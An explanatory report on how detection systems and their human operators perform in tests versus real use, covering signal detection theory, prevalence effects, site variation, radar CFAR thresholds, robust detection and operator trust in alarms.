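# How detection systems in human-machine teams perform in tests and in use

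## Detectors, operators and what a test measures

Detection systems help people find things that are rare, hidden or easy to overlook, such as a tumour on a mammogram, an explosive in air cargo, a wanted face in a crowd or a crack in a turbine blade. In most of them, the machine flags a case and a person, such as a radiologist, baggage screener or police officer, decides what to do. Hospitals, armies and regulators test these systems before relying on them. The test results can be very good, but results in use are often worse. Sometimes the machine makes more mistakes than in the test because real hospitals, roads and airports vary more than the test did. In other cases the machine works as expected, but the people using it get little benefit from it. Telling these cases apart requires some terms, mostly from statistics and the psychology of perception.

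### From score to alarm

In this report, the detector is the machine, which consists of a sensor and an algorithm. It gives each case (a patient, a suitcase, a stretch of road) a score, which is higher the more the case resembles a target. The detector raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold that somebody chose beforehand. The operator is the person who receives the output and acts on it. The operator and detector together make up the team.

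Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard account of why such a device must make errors. His example is a person on a foggy street at night who has to judge whether someone is approaching. The person combines the sound of footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume into a single strength of evidence. That strength varies even when the truth stays the same, because the fog thickens and thins and nerve cells respond differently to identical inputs. A detector's scores vary too. The scores of harmless cases form one bell curve, and the scores of targets form another further to the right, which is equally wide in the simplest version of the theory. The curves overlap, so no threshold can separate all the targets from all the harmless cases.

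The hit rate is the share of real targets that the detector flags (doctors call it sensitivity). The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags. Detectability, or d′ ("d-prime"), expresses how far apart the two curves lie:

d′ = (average target score − average non-target score) / standard deviation

At a d′ of 0, the scores carry no information about which items are targets. At a d′ of 3, a threshold halfway between the two averages correctly sorts about 93% of targets and 93% of non-targets. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′, but lowering it increases both hits and false alarms, and raising it reduces both. A hit rate is therefore almost useless to a buyer without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything has a hit rate of 100%.

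### Why developer and operator disagree

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) uses an invented air-cargo screener as an example. Cazares wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses for managers of detection programmes in the US defence and homeland security departments. In her example, the detector is tested on 10,100 items, and the results would please a developer. It flags 90 of the 100 items that contain explosives (a hit rate of 90%) and 500 of the 10,000 harmless items (a false-alarm rate of 5%).

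The operator, however, received 590 alarms, of which 90 were real. That share, 15%, is the positive predictive value. The absence of an alarm was far more reliable, since 9,500 of the 9,510 items that raised no alarm were harmless.

The low figure comes from prevalence, the share of all cases that are real targets. Harmless items outnumber explosives a hundred to one, so even a small percentage of them swamps the hits. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for prevalence, the relation is

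positive predictive value = H·p / (H·p + F·(1 − p))

One explosive in a hundred items is still far too high a rate for an airport. Suppose the rate is one in 10,000. A million items then contain 100 explosives, of which the detector flags 90, and 999,900 harmless items, of which it flags 49,995. Only 0.18% of the alarms are real. A screener who opened twenty flagged items a shift would work an average of about 28 shifts for each explosive found. If a developer tested the same detector on equal numbers of explosive and harmless items, as a cheap test might, 95% of the alarms would be real.

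| Prevalence | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms for each hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 0.06 |
| 1 in 101 (Cazares's example) | 15% | 5.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 556 |

The detector is identical in all three rows. Its developer wants to know what share of explosives it flags, while its operator wants to know what share of its flags are explosives, so they can reach opposite conclusions about it without either being wrong. Operators who hear mostly false alarms may respond late, ignore the alarms or, as Cazares notes, switch the system off. She advises managers to estimate prevalence early, from historical data or intelligence, while they can still change how people will use the machine (a second detector behind the first is one option). Better engineering alone would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%, to bring the share of alarms that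 are real back up to 15% at a prevalence of one explosive in 10,000, with the hit rate unchanged.

Raising the threshold looks like an easy fix, and the theory shows what it would cost. Landy derives the threshold that gives the best average outcome, in standard deviations above the average non-target:

best threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × [ln(non-targets per target) + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

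If the cargo scores follow equally wide bell curves, the screener's two rates imply a d′ of about 2.9 and a threshold of 1.64. If a missed bomb is as bad as a needless search, the formula puts the best threshold at about 3.04. At that threshold, false alarms in the test fall from 500 to about 12 and nearly four alarms in five are real, but the detector misses 54 of the 100 bombs, which would be unacceptable at an airport. The original threshold is best if a missed bomb is about 59 times as bad as a needless search, or nearly 6,000 times as bad when explosives are one in 10,000. Neither ratio seems too high for an aircraft full of passengers. So a detector whose alarms are nearly all false may be a good detector with a sensible threshold, though the operator bears the burden of that choice.

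Counting is harder when a detector does not examine separate items. A detector for roadside bombs scans a continuous strip of road, so the number of places where it correctly stayed silent depends on whether a "place" is ten metres long or one centimetre. Cazares recommends counting false alarms per hour, per area or per metre instead, and warns that defence documents use the names of these different measures interchangeably. Radiology similarly uses the average number of false marks per case. Converting any of these figures into a false-alarm rate in the sense above requires a further assumption about what counts as one non-target.

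### Three meanings of performance

People use the word "performance" for at least three quantities, and it pays to ask which one a brochure or a paper is quoting.

One of the three figures is how well the detector performs alone in the test. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, calls this standalone performance. The manufacturer runs the detector on images whose true status is known and counts correct and incorrect marks, with no clinician involved. Of the three figures, this is the cheapest to obtain and the easiest to repeat.

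Another measure is the performance of the detector alone in the field, where the definitions are the same but the cases are those that arise in actual use. This is hard to measure because staff open the crates that raised an alarm and load the rest, so a missed explosive may never be counted. The same problem arises in medicine when only some patients have a follow-up examination that settles the diagnosis, and an analysis restricted to those patients can give a wrong answer. Researchers sometimes run a silent trial, in which the detector processes live cases while its output stays hidden from operators. This removes the operator's influence, but someone still has to check whether the detector missed anything in the cases that raised no alarm.

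For a patient or passenger, the important measure is how often the operator and machine together make the correct decision in the field. The team can do worse than the detector alone if operators disregard correct alarms, or better if they catch what the machine misses.

Any two of these can differ. A new model of scanner may lower the detector's hit rate in the field, but the team's results can still look fine because the radiologists, who look at every image anyway, find the tumours it no longer marks. Or the detector may perform as well in use as it did in the test, but the team gains nothing because the operators soon began to ignore it. A single comparison of test figures with outcomes in use cannot distinguish between these cases.

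Regulators agree, at least in their guidance, that the team should be tested. One of the ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), is to assess the "human-AI team" in the intended environment "rather than just the device in isolation". This is difficult when a disease is rare. If five patients in a thousand have it, a field test needs 20,000 patients to include 100 with the disease. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) therefore allows a retrospective reader study instead, in which clinicians read a collection of old images with and without the detector. Such a study measures the team in a laboratory, where the clinicians know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. They may also notice that the collection contains far more disease than their usual work and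 read differently because of it, an effect that FDA calls context bias. A good reader study is better evidence about the team than any standalone test, but it does not test how the team performs in the clinic.

General-purpose AI models also have this problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap" between how these models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world.

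### What changes between test and field

A detector may perform differently in a test and in use simply because the equipment differs. Images vary with the make and model of the scanner, the scanning protocol, the contrast agent and the way a technician positions a probe, and FDA asks manufacturers to examine how these factors affect the detector. It also tells those who reuse test images to retire any that come from outdated equipment, since a test set can become outdated even if its images stay the same.

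The population in a test also differs from the population in use. IMDRF lists age, sex, ethnicity, geography and medical condition among the characteristics that test data should represent. A test with the right proportion of sick patients can still give misleading results if they all have advanced disease with large, obvious tumours. Surroundings matter most for detectors that work outdoors, where a road may contain kinds of rocks and buried rubbish that the test track did not.

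Prevalence in a test almost always differs from prevalence in the field, usually because the developer intended it to. Adding extra diseased cases makes a test affordable, and in principle it doesn't change the hit rate or the false-alarm rate, because each is calculated from targets or non-targets alone. Cazares recommends testing with half the items as threats, then calculating the positive predictive value from the two measured rates and an estimate of prevalence in the field. That works for the detector alone, provided the added targets resemble those in the field. It is no longer reliable when the test includes a person, because people shift their threshold when targets become rare. According to Landy, the evidence suggests that they also choose it badly when targets and non-targets are far from evenly split.

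Weapon scanners, unlike tumour detectors, face adversaries who have every reason to pack a bomb in a way the developer did not try. If a scanner's weaknesses are published, its test results can therefore lose their value even though the machine and the passengers have not changed.

The last difference is the operator's workload. A clinician in a study works through a list of cases in a quiet room, without the queue and phone calls of a normal weekday. Cazares suggests that operators fill in workload and usability questionnaires straight after using the detector in a realistic setting, so that managers learn early how well it will suit the people who must work with it.

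This variation occurs at two levels. Within one site, scores differ from patient to patient and even between two scans of the same patient. Between sites, the whole curve shifts, so a hospital whose scanner gives slightly brighter images may have consistently more false alarms. Collecting more cases at one site improves the estimate of variation within that site but doesn't show how other sites differ. A developer with 10,000 scans from each of five hospitals can state the average false-alarm rate at those five very precisely, but for predicting the rate at a sixth, the sample size is closer to five than to 50,000. A large total in a test report therefore calls for caution, and FDA asks manufacturers to give both statistical and clinical justification for any pooling of data from several sites.

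Every test contains an often unstated assumption about how much conditions in the field will vary. When they vary more than assumed, more scores fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

### How operator and detector share the work

The effect of a detector's errors depends on the operator's place in the process. In the cargo example, trained staff search the flagged items by hand, and everything else goes straight onto the aircraft. The staff can rule out the 500 false alarms, but they never look at the items containing the ten explosives that the detector missed, so the team's hit rate can't exceed the detector's 90%. Medical triage software that declares some scans normal and removes them from the radiologist's list limits the team's hit rate in the same way.

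When the detector is used as a second reader, the clinician examines the whole image unaided before seeing the detector's marks. A tumour that the detector misses is then lost only if the clinician missed it too. In concurrent reading, the marks are available from the start, which may save time but means that the clinician no longer forms an independent first opinion. FDA suggests that a study of a second-reader device can record the unaided and aided readings in one sitting, while a study of concurrent reading needs two sessions at least four weeks apart, so that clinicians forget the images. In a one-sitting study, a clinician who knows that help is coming may report too little on the unaided reading, which makes the detector look more useful than it is.

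In monitoring with takeover, the machine has authority to act, and the operator watches and steps in when something goes wrong. One example is a car that brakes for pedestrians by itself while the driver supervises. When its detector misses a pedestrian, the driver has no alarm to review. The driver has to see the pedestrian, realise that the car is not going to brake, and act, all within a second or two and perhaps after months in which the car braked every time.

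## What the mathematics predicts when the field varies more than the test

Suppose a developer tests a tumour detector at one hospital. Non-targets score 0 on average and targets score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer sets the threshold at 2. The share of a bell curve above a threshold depends only on how many standard deviations separate the threshold from the curve's average, so two short formulas give the detector's error rates:

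hit rate = Φ((average target score − threshold) / standard deviation)

false-alarm rate = Φ((average non-target score − threshold) / standard deviation)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The hit rate is Φ(1), or 84%, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−2), or 2.3%.

When the detector goes into use elsewhere, the two averages stay the same, but the standard deviation is 1.5, larger than the developer assumed, so d′ is 2 instead of 3. The hit rate falls to Φ(0.67), or 75%, and the false-alarm rate rises to Φ(−1.33), or 9.1%.

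In the field, the detector loses about one hit in nine, while its false alarms quadruple, because the threshold lies further out in the tail of the non-target curve, where widening the curve adds proportionally most. Low prevalence magnifies the difference. Among 10,000 patients of whom 1% have a tumour, the detector would produce 84 hits and 225 false alarms at the test rates, a positive predictive value of 27%. At the field rates, it would produce 75 hits and 903 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would drop to 8%. The calculation optimistically assumes that the operator would handle 978 alarms the same way as 309.

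### The same spread from differences between sites

We can't tell from the figure of 1.5 where the extra spread comes from. The developer may have been right that scores at any one hospital have a standard deviation of 1, and missed only that hospital averages also vary, with a standard deviation of 1.118. When sources of variation are independent, their variances add, and 1² + 1.118² = 1.5².

Two equally busy hospitals both keep the threshold at 2. At one, a brighter scanner raises every score by 1.118, so non-targets average 1.118 and targets 4.118, giving 98% hits and 19% false alarms. At the other, every score is shifted down by 1.118, giving 45% hits and 0.1% false alarms. Pooling the two gives 72% hits and 9.5% false alarms, which is far from the rates at either hospital but close to the 75% and 9.1% of the single wide curve. The match is exact if there are many hospitals and their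 shifts follow a bell curve.

Staff at the two hospitals would also form opposite opinions of the detector. At a prevalence of 1%, one alarm in twenty is real at the high-scoring hospital, and five in six are real at the low-scoring one. The low-scoring hospital has the much more serious problem, since its detector misses more than half the tumours, but its radiologists see alarms that are usually right.

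Pooling groups can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Statisticians usually study this effect with the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) explains that a single threshold gives each group of patients a different pair of error rates, so the pooled curve differs from the groups' own curves even when the detector separates sick from healthy equally well in every group. If the disease is equally common in every group, the pooled curve normally lies below the groups' curves, and the detector looks worse than it is.

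If prevalence also differs between hospitals, pooled figures can make the detector look better than it is. Suppose the high-scoring hospital is a cancer centre that sees 90% of the tumours and only 10% of the healthy patients. The pooled figures become 93% hits and 2.0% false alarms, which beats the original test even though the detector has not improved. The apparent gain arises because patients at the cancer centre both score higher and are more likely to have a tumour. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) therefore recommends measuring performance within each centre and then averaging, with each centre weighted by its share of the diseased patients. This removes the spurious gain, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the detector also needs to know how much performance varies between centres, which an average does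 not show.

### Resetting the threshold

The obvious fix is to let each hospital choose its own threshold. If hospitals differ only by a shift in their scores, this fully corrects the problem. A threshold of 3.118 at the high-scoring hospital and 0.882 at the low-scoring one brings both back to 84% hits and 2.3% false alarms. This is also fairly easy to do, because setting a false-alarm rate requires only the scores of healthy patients, which a hospital has plenty of.

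*Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) describes a performance measure built on this idea, the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which Janes and Pepe proposed in 2009. The curve gives the overall hit rate when each group's threshold is set to produce the same false-alarm rate. The paper recommends it when scores shift between groups but the overlap between sick and healthy people's scores stays the same. When the overlap changes, the paper recommends looking at each group's curve separately.

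Changed overlap is where resetting reaches its limit. If scores within every hospital really have a standard deviation of 1.5, no threshold recovers the test result:

| Standard deviation | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per hit at 1% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (test) | 2 | 84% | 2.3% | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 84% | 15.9% | 18.7 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 75% | 9.1% | 12.1 |
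| 1.5 | 3 | 50% | 2.3% | 4.5 |

Keeping false alarms at 2.3% requires a threshold of 3, which leaves half the tumours unflagged. Only a better detector or better images would restore the lost separation.

A hospital could easily fail to notice which situation it is in. If all its scores had shifted up by 1, it would also settle on a threshold of 3 and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, but its hit rate would be 84%. Someone who tuned the detector by counting false alarms would report success in both cases. Plotting healthy patients' scores would reveal the wider spread, but the hospital would need confirmed tumour cases to see how the hit rate had changed.

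Operators can at least tell from the number of alarms that something has changed. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) describes a case in computer-network security in which about 2,500 detectors, each with its own constantly updated model of normal traffic, produced some two million scores in five hours. With that many detectors, nobody can tune each threshold by hand. The paper's method converts each score into a p-value, the probability, under the detector's own model, of an event at least as unlikely as the one observed. If the detectors raise an alarm whenever the p-value is below one in 10,000, two million scores should produce at most 200 alarms on average, whatever the shape of the models.

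The guarantee no longer holds when real traffic differs from the model, so Bridges and his coauthors treat an alarm rate above the limit as a sign that the model needs refitting. The same reasoning applies to the hospitals. If the test figures predict 309 alarms per 10,000 patients, then a count of 978, or the 54 that the low-scoring hospital would get, is reason to suspect that the figures don't apply there, long before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses.

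### Radar and the local estimate of noise

Radar engineers have been resetting thresholds automatically since the 1960s, because they had no choice. A radar divides the area it scans into cells and measures the power of the echo from each. Even an empty cell returns some power, from noise in the receiver and from clutter (unwanted echoes off waves, rain or land). In the simplest model this power follows an exponential distribution, in which

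false-alarm probability = exp(−threshold / average noise power)

Doubling the noise power halves the exponent, which is the same as taking the square root of the false-alarm probability. A probability of one in a million becomes one in a thousand, so a radar that tests a million cells a second would go from one false alarm a second to a thousand. In *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR)*, a set of lectures given at Tel Aviv University, Levanon doubles the noise amplitude instead, which quadruples the power and raises the probability from 0.00001 to 0.056. These increases are much larger than the fourfold rise in the tumour example because a radar's threshold is much further out in the tail.

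The standard remedy is the constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector, which estimates the noise around each cell before judging it. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, sets out how the classic version works. The detector skips a few guard cells on either side of the cell under test, in case a large target has spilled into them. It adds up the power in N reference cells beyond the guard cells, multiplies the sum by a constant τ, and raises an alarm if the cell under test exceeds the result. For exponential noise,

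false-alarm probability = (1 + τ)^−N

The noise power does not appear in the formula, so the rate stays the same whether the sea is calm or rough.

This reduces sensitivity slightly. With 32 reference cells and a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000, τ is 0.334, so the threshold is 10.7 times the average reference cell. If engineers knew the noise power exactly, a threshold of 9.2 times that power would be enough. For a target that returns ten times as much power as the clutter on average, the higher threshold lowers the hit rate from 43% to 38%. Weinberg reports that radar designers have generally thought this loss worthwhile, because too many false alarms confuse operators and make them miss real targets.

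All this holds only if the reference cells resemble the cell under test. If one of the 32 contains another ship whose echo is 100 times the background, the threshold rises to about four times its proper level, and a ship in the cell under test may go undetected, which engineers call masking. The threshold can also be wrong near a boundary between two kinds of clutter, such as a coastline. Suppose the clutter is ten times stronger on one side, and the cell under test lies just inside that side while half its reference cells lie on the weaker side. The false-alarm probability then rises from one in 10,000 to roughly six in 1,000. If the cell under test is instead just inside the weaker side, the threshold is so high that real targets go undetected.

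Engineers have devised many variants to deal with this, and each works well against one kind of bad reference cell. Using only the noisier of the two sides suppresses false alarms at boundaries but makes masking worse. By Levanon's figures, it also requires 0.1 to 0.3 decibels more signal (2% to 7% more power) in uniform noise. Using only the quieter side reduces masking but allows more false alarms at boundaries. Another variant ranks the reference cells and uses, say, the second largest instead of the sum, so that one intruding ship does little harm. *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) proposes another way to estimate the background from contaminated samples.

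Even when the reference cells are representative, the formula may assume the wrong noise distribution. According to Weinberg, the exponential model suited the coarse radars of the 1960s. At higher resolution, sea clutter had a much longer tail, and the old detectors either lost their constant false-alarm rate or gave up too much sensitivity to keep it. *Restoring CFAR Validity for Single-Channel IoT Sensor Streams* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch in small sensors that sum 128 squared readings at a time. These sums vary far less, relative to their average, than exponential noise does, so the classic formulas put the threshold about 54 standard deviations above the bulk of the noise. The actual false-alarm rate then depended entirely on bursts of interference, which the formulas ignore.

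In *Impact of covariance mismatched training samples on constant false alarm rate detectors*, Besson (2020) simulated radars with several channels, which have to learn from training samples how the noise in one channel relates to the noise in the others. He generated 50 random mismatches between training noise and actual noise, with the power off by up to roughly a factor of four in either direction. Two well-known detectors, set for a false-alarm probability of one in 1,000, exceeded it on average, by amounts that varied widely between mismatches. A more tolerant design brought the average back to about one in 1,000, but the standard deviation was as large as the average. When he examined hits and false alarms together, the false-alarm probability was sometimes off by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

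Besson chose these mismatches himself, so the factors don't describe any particular radar. He concludes more generally that a strictly constant rate looks nearly impossible when the training samples are unrepresentative. He suggests collecting some extra samples that do match.

### Designing for the worst case

A designer who can't measure local conditions can instead prepare for the worst of them. In the tumour example, suppose the developer believes only that the standard deviation lies between 1 and 1.5, and promises hospitals no more than 2.3% false alarms. That requires a threshold of 3. At a hospital with a standard deviation of 1.5, false alarms are 2.3% and the detector finds 50% of tumours. At an ordinary hospital with a standard deviation of 1, false alarms drop to 0.1%, but the detector still finds only 50% of tumours, compared with 84% at the original threshold. The ordinary hospital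 therefore misses 34 more tumours in every hundred because the threshold was set for more variable conditions than its own. The promise also fails if the standard deviation is far enough outside the range the developer assumed. At a standard deviation of 2, false alarms reach 6.7%.

Robust detection theory, which dates to Peter Huber's work in 1965, aims to provide less wasteful protection. The designer first specifies a set of distributions that the scores might follow, for example "the bell curve from the test, except that up to 1% of readings could be anything". The designer then finds the two distributions in that set, one for targets and one for non-targets, that are hardest to tell apart. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) describes the intuition as making them "as similar as possible". The designer builds the best test for that pair. Every other pair in the set is easier, so the test's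 error rates on those pairs will be no higher than on the hardest one.

*Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2017) recounts Huber's result that, for the kind of contamination in the example, the best test is an ordinary one with a limit on how much any single reading can count. With the two bell curves from the tumour test, a reading of x contributes 3x − 4.5 to the evidence for a target (the logarithm of how many times likelier the reading is from a target than from a non-target). Suppose a detector combines ten readings of the same spot. Nine come out at 0 and together contribute −40.5. The tenth is a glitch of 20 and contributes +55.5, so the total is +15 and a tumour looks almost certain. If the designer caps each contribution at 5 in either direction, the total becomes −35.5 and the glitch no longer changes the result.

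Readings between the caps count for as much as they did before. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows this for a closely related kind of uncertainty. But capping discards part of the evidence from genuine strong readings, even if the equipment never glitches. A cap of 5 takes effect at a reading of about 3.2, and more than two in five readings from a real tumour are higher than that. Capping also does not help a detector that judges each case on a single score, because a high score stays above the threshold after it is capped.

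Miridakis, Tsiftsis and Yang (2020), in *Generalized Energy Detection Under Generalized Noise Channels*, calculated and simulated how different kinds of noise affect detectors of radio transmissions. The usual detector adds up the squares of its readings, which gives large readings great influence. A robust version raises each reading to the power 0.1 instead. In noise with frequent spikes, the robust version detected signals about 6 decibels weaker (a quarter of the power) as well as the usual detector detected the stronger ones. In ordinary bell-curve noise, the usual detector was better. When the level of that ordinary noise was uncertain, all the versions performed about equally badly, so robustness to spikes did not protect against a wrong noise level.

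When the noise level is uncertain, the designer can build that uncertainty into the detector. Wang, Chen and Chen (2014), in *Novel energy detection using uniform noise distribution*, averaged over every noise power in a range, which an engineer could work out from the receiver's operating temperatures. In their simulations, the resulting detectors beat a conventional one that estimated the noise from 10 or 20 samples. But every detector did worse when the range widened from 0.7–1.3 to 0.5–1.5, and the advantage of the new ones shrank. The new detectors did only slightly worse when the noise followed a different distribution from the one assumed, which suggests that a roughly correct range matters more than the exact shape within it. Fu and Lang (2026), in *Energy Detection for Cognitive Radio with Distributional Uncertainty and Signal Variety*, derive bounds on misses and false alarms that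 hold across a family of distributions, without assuming that the noise has one true distribution.

*Minimax Robust Detection* (2021), a survey, finds that robust detectors are still not widespread in practice despite decades of theory, even though switching to one often takes only a simple change to the score. It advises practitioners to try them. They seem most attractive where a detector combines many readings and the main worry is occasional freak values. They are a poor substitute for resetting the threshold at sites where scores shift. A developer who wanted to guarantee no more than 2.3% false alarms at both of the shifted hospitals with one threshold would have to set it at 3.118, and the low-scoring hospital would then find 11% of its tumours.

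### What the normal model leaves out

All the tumour calculations assume that the field contains the same kinds of target as the test, only with more variable scores. Suppose instead that a fifth of the tumours in the field are of a type absent from the test, with an average score of 1. The detector flags 16% of them, and its overall hit rate falls from 84% to 70%. The false-alarm rate does not change, and the number of alarms falls only from 309 to about 296 per 10,000 patients, so neither of the easy checks would reveal the problem. Network security has an extreme version of this problem, because many of its detectors work by matching the patterns of known attacks and can miss an attack that fits none of them.

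Real scores may also be skewed, and how much this matters depends on the threshold. If scores follow an exponential distribution, a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation underestimates false alarms at high thresholds. At two standard deviations above the average, it predicts 2.3% when the true rate is 5%, an error that a hospital might tolerate. At four standard deviations, it predicts 0.003% when the true rate is 0.7%, which is too low by a factor of more than 200. Thresholds that high are common where targets are very rare, and a test of a few thousand cases contains almost no scores in that range to check the curve against.

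Adversaries are even harder to fit into the model, because their cases don't arrive at random. Someone who knows how a CFAR radar works could raise the threshold over the real target by placing decoys in the reference cells. A smuggler who knows a scanner's weaknesses could push its hit rate close to zero, even if the test had measured every average and standard deviation correctly.

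## What the mathematics predicts for operator and detector together

In the tumour example, the detector's d′ fell from 3 in the test to 2 in the field. A radiologist also looks at every image, sees whether the detector has raised an alarm, and decides whether to recall the patient. Suppose her unaided d′ is 2, so that on her internal scale of suspicion healthy patients average 0 and patients with tumours average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Signal detection theory puts an upper limit on how well she and the detector can do together, and shows how much performance they lose if she doesn't know the detector has got worse.

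### Two cutoffs instead of one

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, model a person who receives a yes-or-no alarm and also has evidence of her own. They assume that she and her employer want the same outcome, that an error is equally bad whether or not the alarm sounded, and that every decision is a yes or a no. They also assume that cases are independent of one another, that the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the alarm doesn't change how well she judges her own evidence. The most important assumption, and the least likely to hold, is that her impression is uncorrelated with the detector's score among cases with the same true condition.

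An alarm is evidence of a tumour, so after one the radiologist should need less evidence of her own before she recalls the patient. Silence is evidence against a tumour, so she should then need more. The model gives the strength of evidence she should require, as a likelihood ratio (how many times likelier the image is from a tumour patient than from a healthy one):

after an alarm: (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (non-targets per target) × F / H

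after silence: (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (non-targets per target) × (1 − F) / (1 − H)

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same approach, taking the formula for an unaided person and replacing prevalence with the probability of a target given an alarm, or given no alarm.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that missing a tumour is 99 times as bad as recalling a healthy patient. At a prevalence of 1%, this offsets the rarity of tumours, so an unaided radiologist should recall every patient who scores above 1, halfway between the averages for healthy patients and patients with tumours. At the test rates (84% hits, 2.3% false alarms), an alarm multiplies the odds of a tumour by 37 and silence divides them by 6.2. Her best cutoffs are then −0.8 after an alarm and 1.9 after silence. After an alarm, she should recall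 the patient unless the image looks clearly healthier than that of an average healthy patient. After silence, she should recall the patient only if the image looks almost as suspicious as that of an average tumour, or more so.

### The best the two can do

If the detector passed on its full score instead of a bare alarm, and the radiologist combined it perfectly with her own evidence, their joint d′ would be √(d′H² + d′A²), where H now stands for the human and A for the aid. A yes-or-no alarm discards part of the score. Meyer and Kuchar computed the best joint value for many pairs of d′, adjusting the aid's threshold each time, and found that a simple correction accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the results:

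best joint d′ ≈ √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 × d′H × d′A)

If the radiologist has a d′ of 2 and the detector a d′ of 3, the best d′ they can reach together is 3.35. If the detector's d′ falls to 2, the best joint d′ falls to 2.61. If the conditions that increased the spread of the detector's scores also increase the spread of hers by half, her d′ falls to 1.33 and the best joint d′ to 2.23. Even a perfectly rational radiologist then adds little to the detector's own d′ of 2.

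These are upper limits. They require her to use both cutoffs correctly, and they require independent evidence. They also require a detector threshold that suits the pair, as *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology paper, points out. The supplement also gives exact formulas for any threshold:

team hit rate = H × (operator's hit rate after an alarm) + (1 − H) × (operator's hit rate after silence)

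The formula for false alarms is the same, with F in place of H. With the detector's threshold at 2, the exact joint d′ is 3.13 in the test and 2.57 in the field, a little below the approximation in both cases.

A pair improves most on its better member when the two are about equally good. In Meyer and Kuchar's figures, a person with a d′ of 1 reaches about 1.3 with an equally good aid, but only 1.08 with an aid whose d′ is 0.5. With an aid whose d′ is 2, the pair reaches 2.06, so the person contributes almost nothing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to reach a similar conclusion. They measure how much of an outcome depends on the human and apply the measure to autonomous weapons. The human share is often low, even when the human has major functions. A rule that a person must approve each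 decision is therefore a poor indication of how much that person affects the result.

### Believing the data sheet

Douer and Meyer's model assumes that the person knows how well the machine performs and that its performance doesn't change. A radiologist who has only the detector's data sheet doesn't know how well it performs in use.

The size of her mistake is easy to calculate. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between her two cutoffs should equal the log odds ratio of the detector's hits and false alarms:

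warranted difference = ln(H / F) − ln[(1 − H) / (1 − F)]

It does not depend on prevalence, the costs or her own skill. It is 5.4 with the test rates and 3.4 with the field rates. If she trusts the data sheet and her own d′ is still 2, she gives the alarm 1.6 times the weight she should.

The table shows the consequences among 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a tumour. The last two rows describe a much worse site, where the detector's scores have a standard deviation of 3 and its d′ is 1.

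| Situation | Tumours found | Healthy patients recalled | Joint d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist alone | 84 | 1,571 | 2.00 |
| With the detector, at test rates | 92 | 450 | 3.13 |
| In the field, she knows the field rates | 89 | 924 | 2.57 |
| In the field, she believes the test rates | 88 | 966 | 2.48 |
| Much worse site, she knows the rates there | 86 | 1,387 | 2.15 |
| Much worse site, she believes the test rates | 83 | 2,182 | 1.71 |

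In the ordinary field case, her false belief does little damage. It leads to about one more missed tumour and 42 more unnecessary recalls. If one miss counts as much as 99 recalls, that is about a fifth of the total loss since the test, and the rest comes from the detector. Her behaviour changes more than these totals reflect. She dismisses 21% of the detector's false alarms when she should dismiss 48%, and she finds 54% of the tumours it misses when she could find 64%. But she also recalls fewer healthy patients when the detector is silent and catches more tumours when it raises an alarm, which offsets much of the harm.

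At the much worse site, the same belief leads her to find fewer tumours and recall about 600 more healthy patients than she would with no detector. With these numbers, the joint d′ stays above her unaided level, despite her mistaken belief, until the standard deviation of the detector's scores passes about 2.2, a little over twice what the developer assumed.

### When each partner drags the other down

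Meyer and Kuchar calculate how the team's performance changes with the distance the person sets between the two cutoffs, relative to the best distance. Performance approaches that of the person alone as the distance shrinks to zero, and that of the aid alone as the distance grows very large, because the person then just obeys the aid.

Overtrust is therefore dangerous when the aid is worse than the person. Distrusting such an aid does little harm, because a radiologist who ignores a poor detector still performs at her own d′ of 2.

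When a detector is much better than its operator, the danger is that the operator will trust it too little. For example, a detector with a d′ of 3 and a threshold halfway between the averages for tumours and healthy patients correctly classifies 93.3% of an even mix of the two on its own. If a novice with a d′ of 1 makes the final decision and gives the alarm half the weight it deserves, the team gets 91.5% right. If she ignores the alarm, the figure falls to 69%. Perfect weighting would improve on the detector alone by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the hospital could lose far more accuracy than it could gain by involving her. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that designers should worry most about misplaced trust when the operator and detector differ greatly in ability. They read earlier experiments as showing that people rely too much on worthless aids and too little on good ones.

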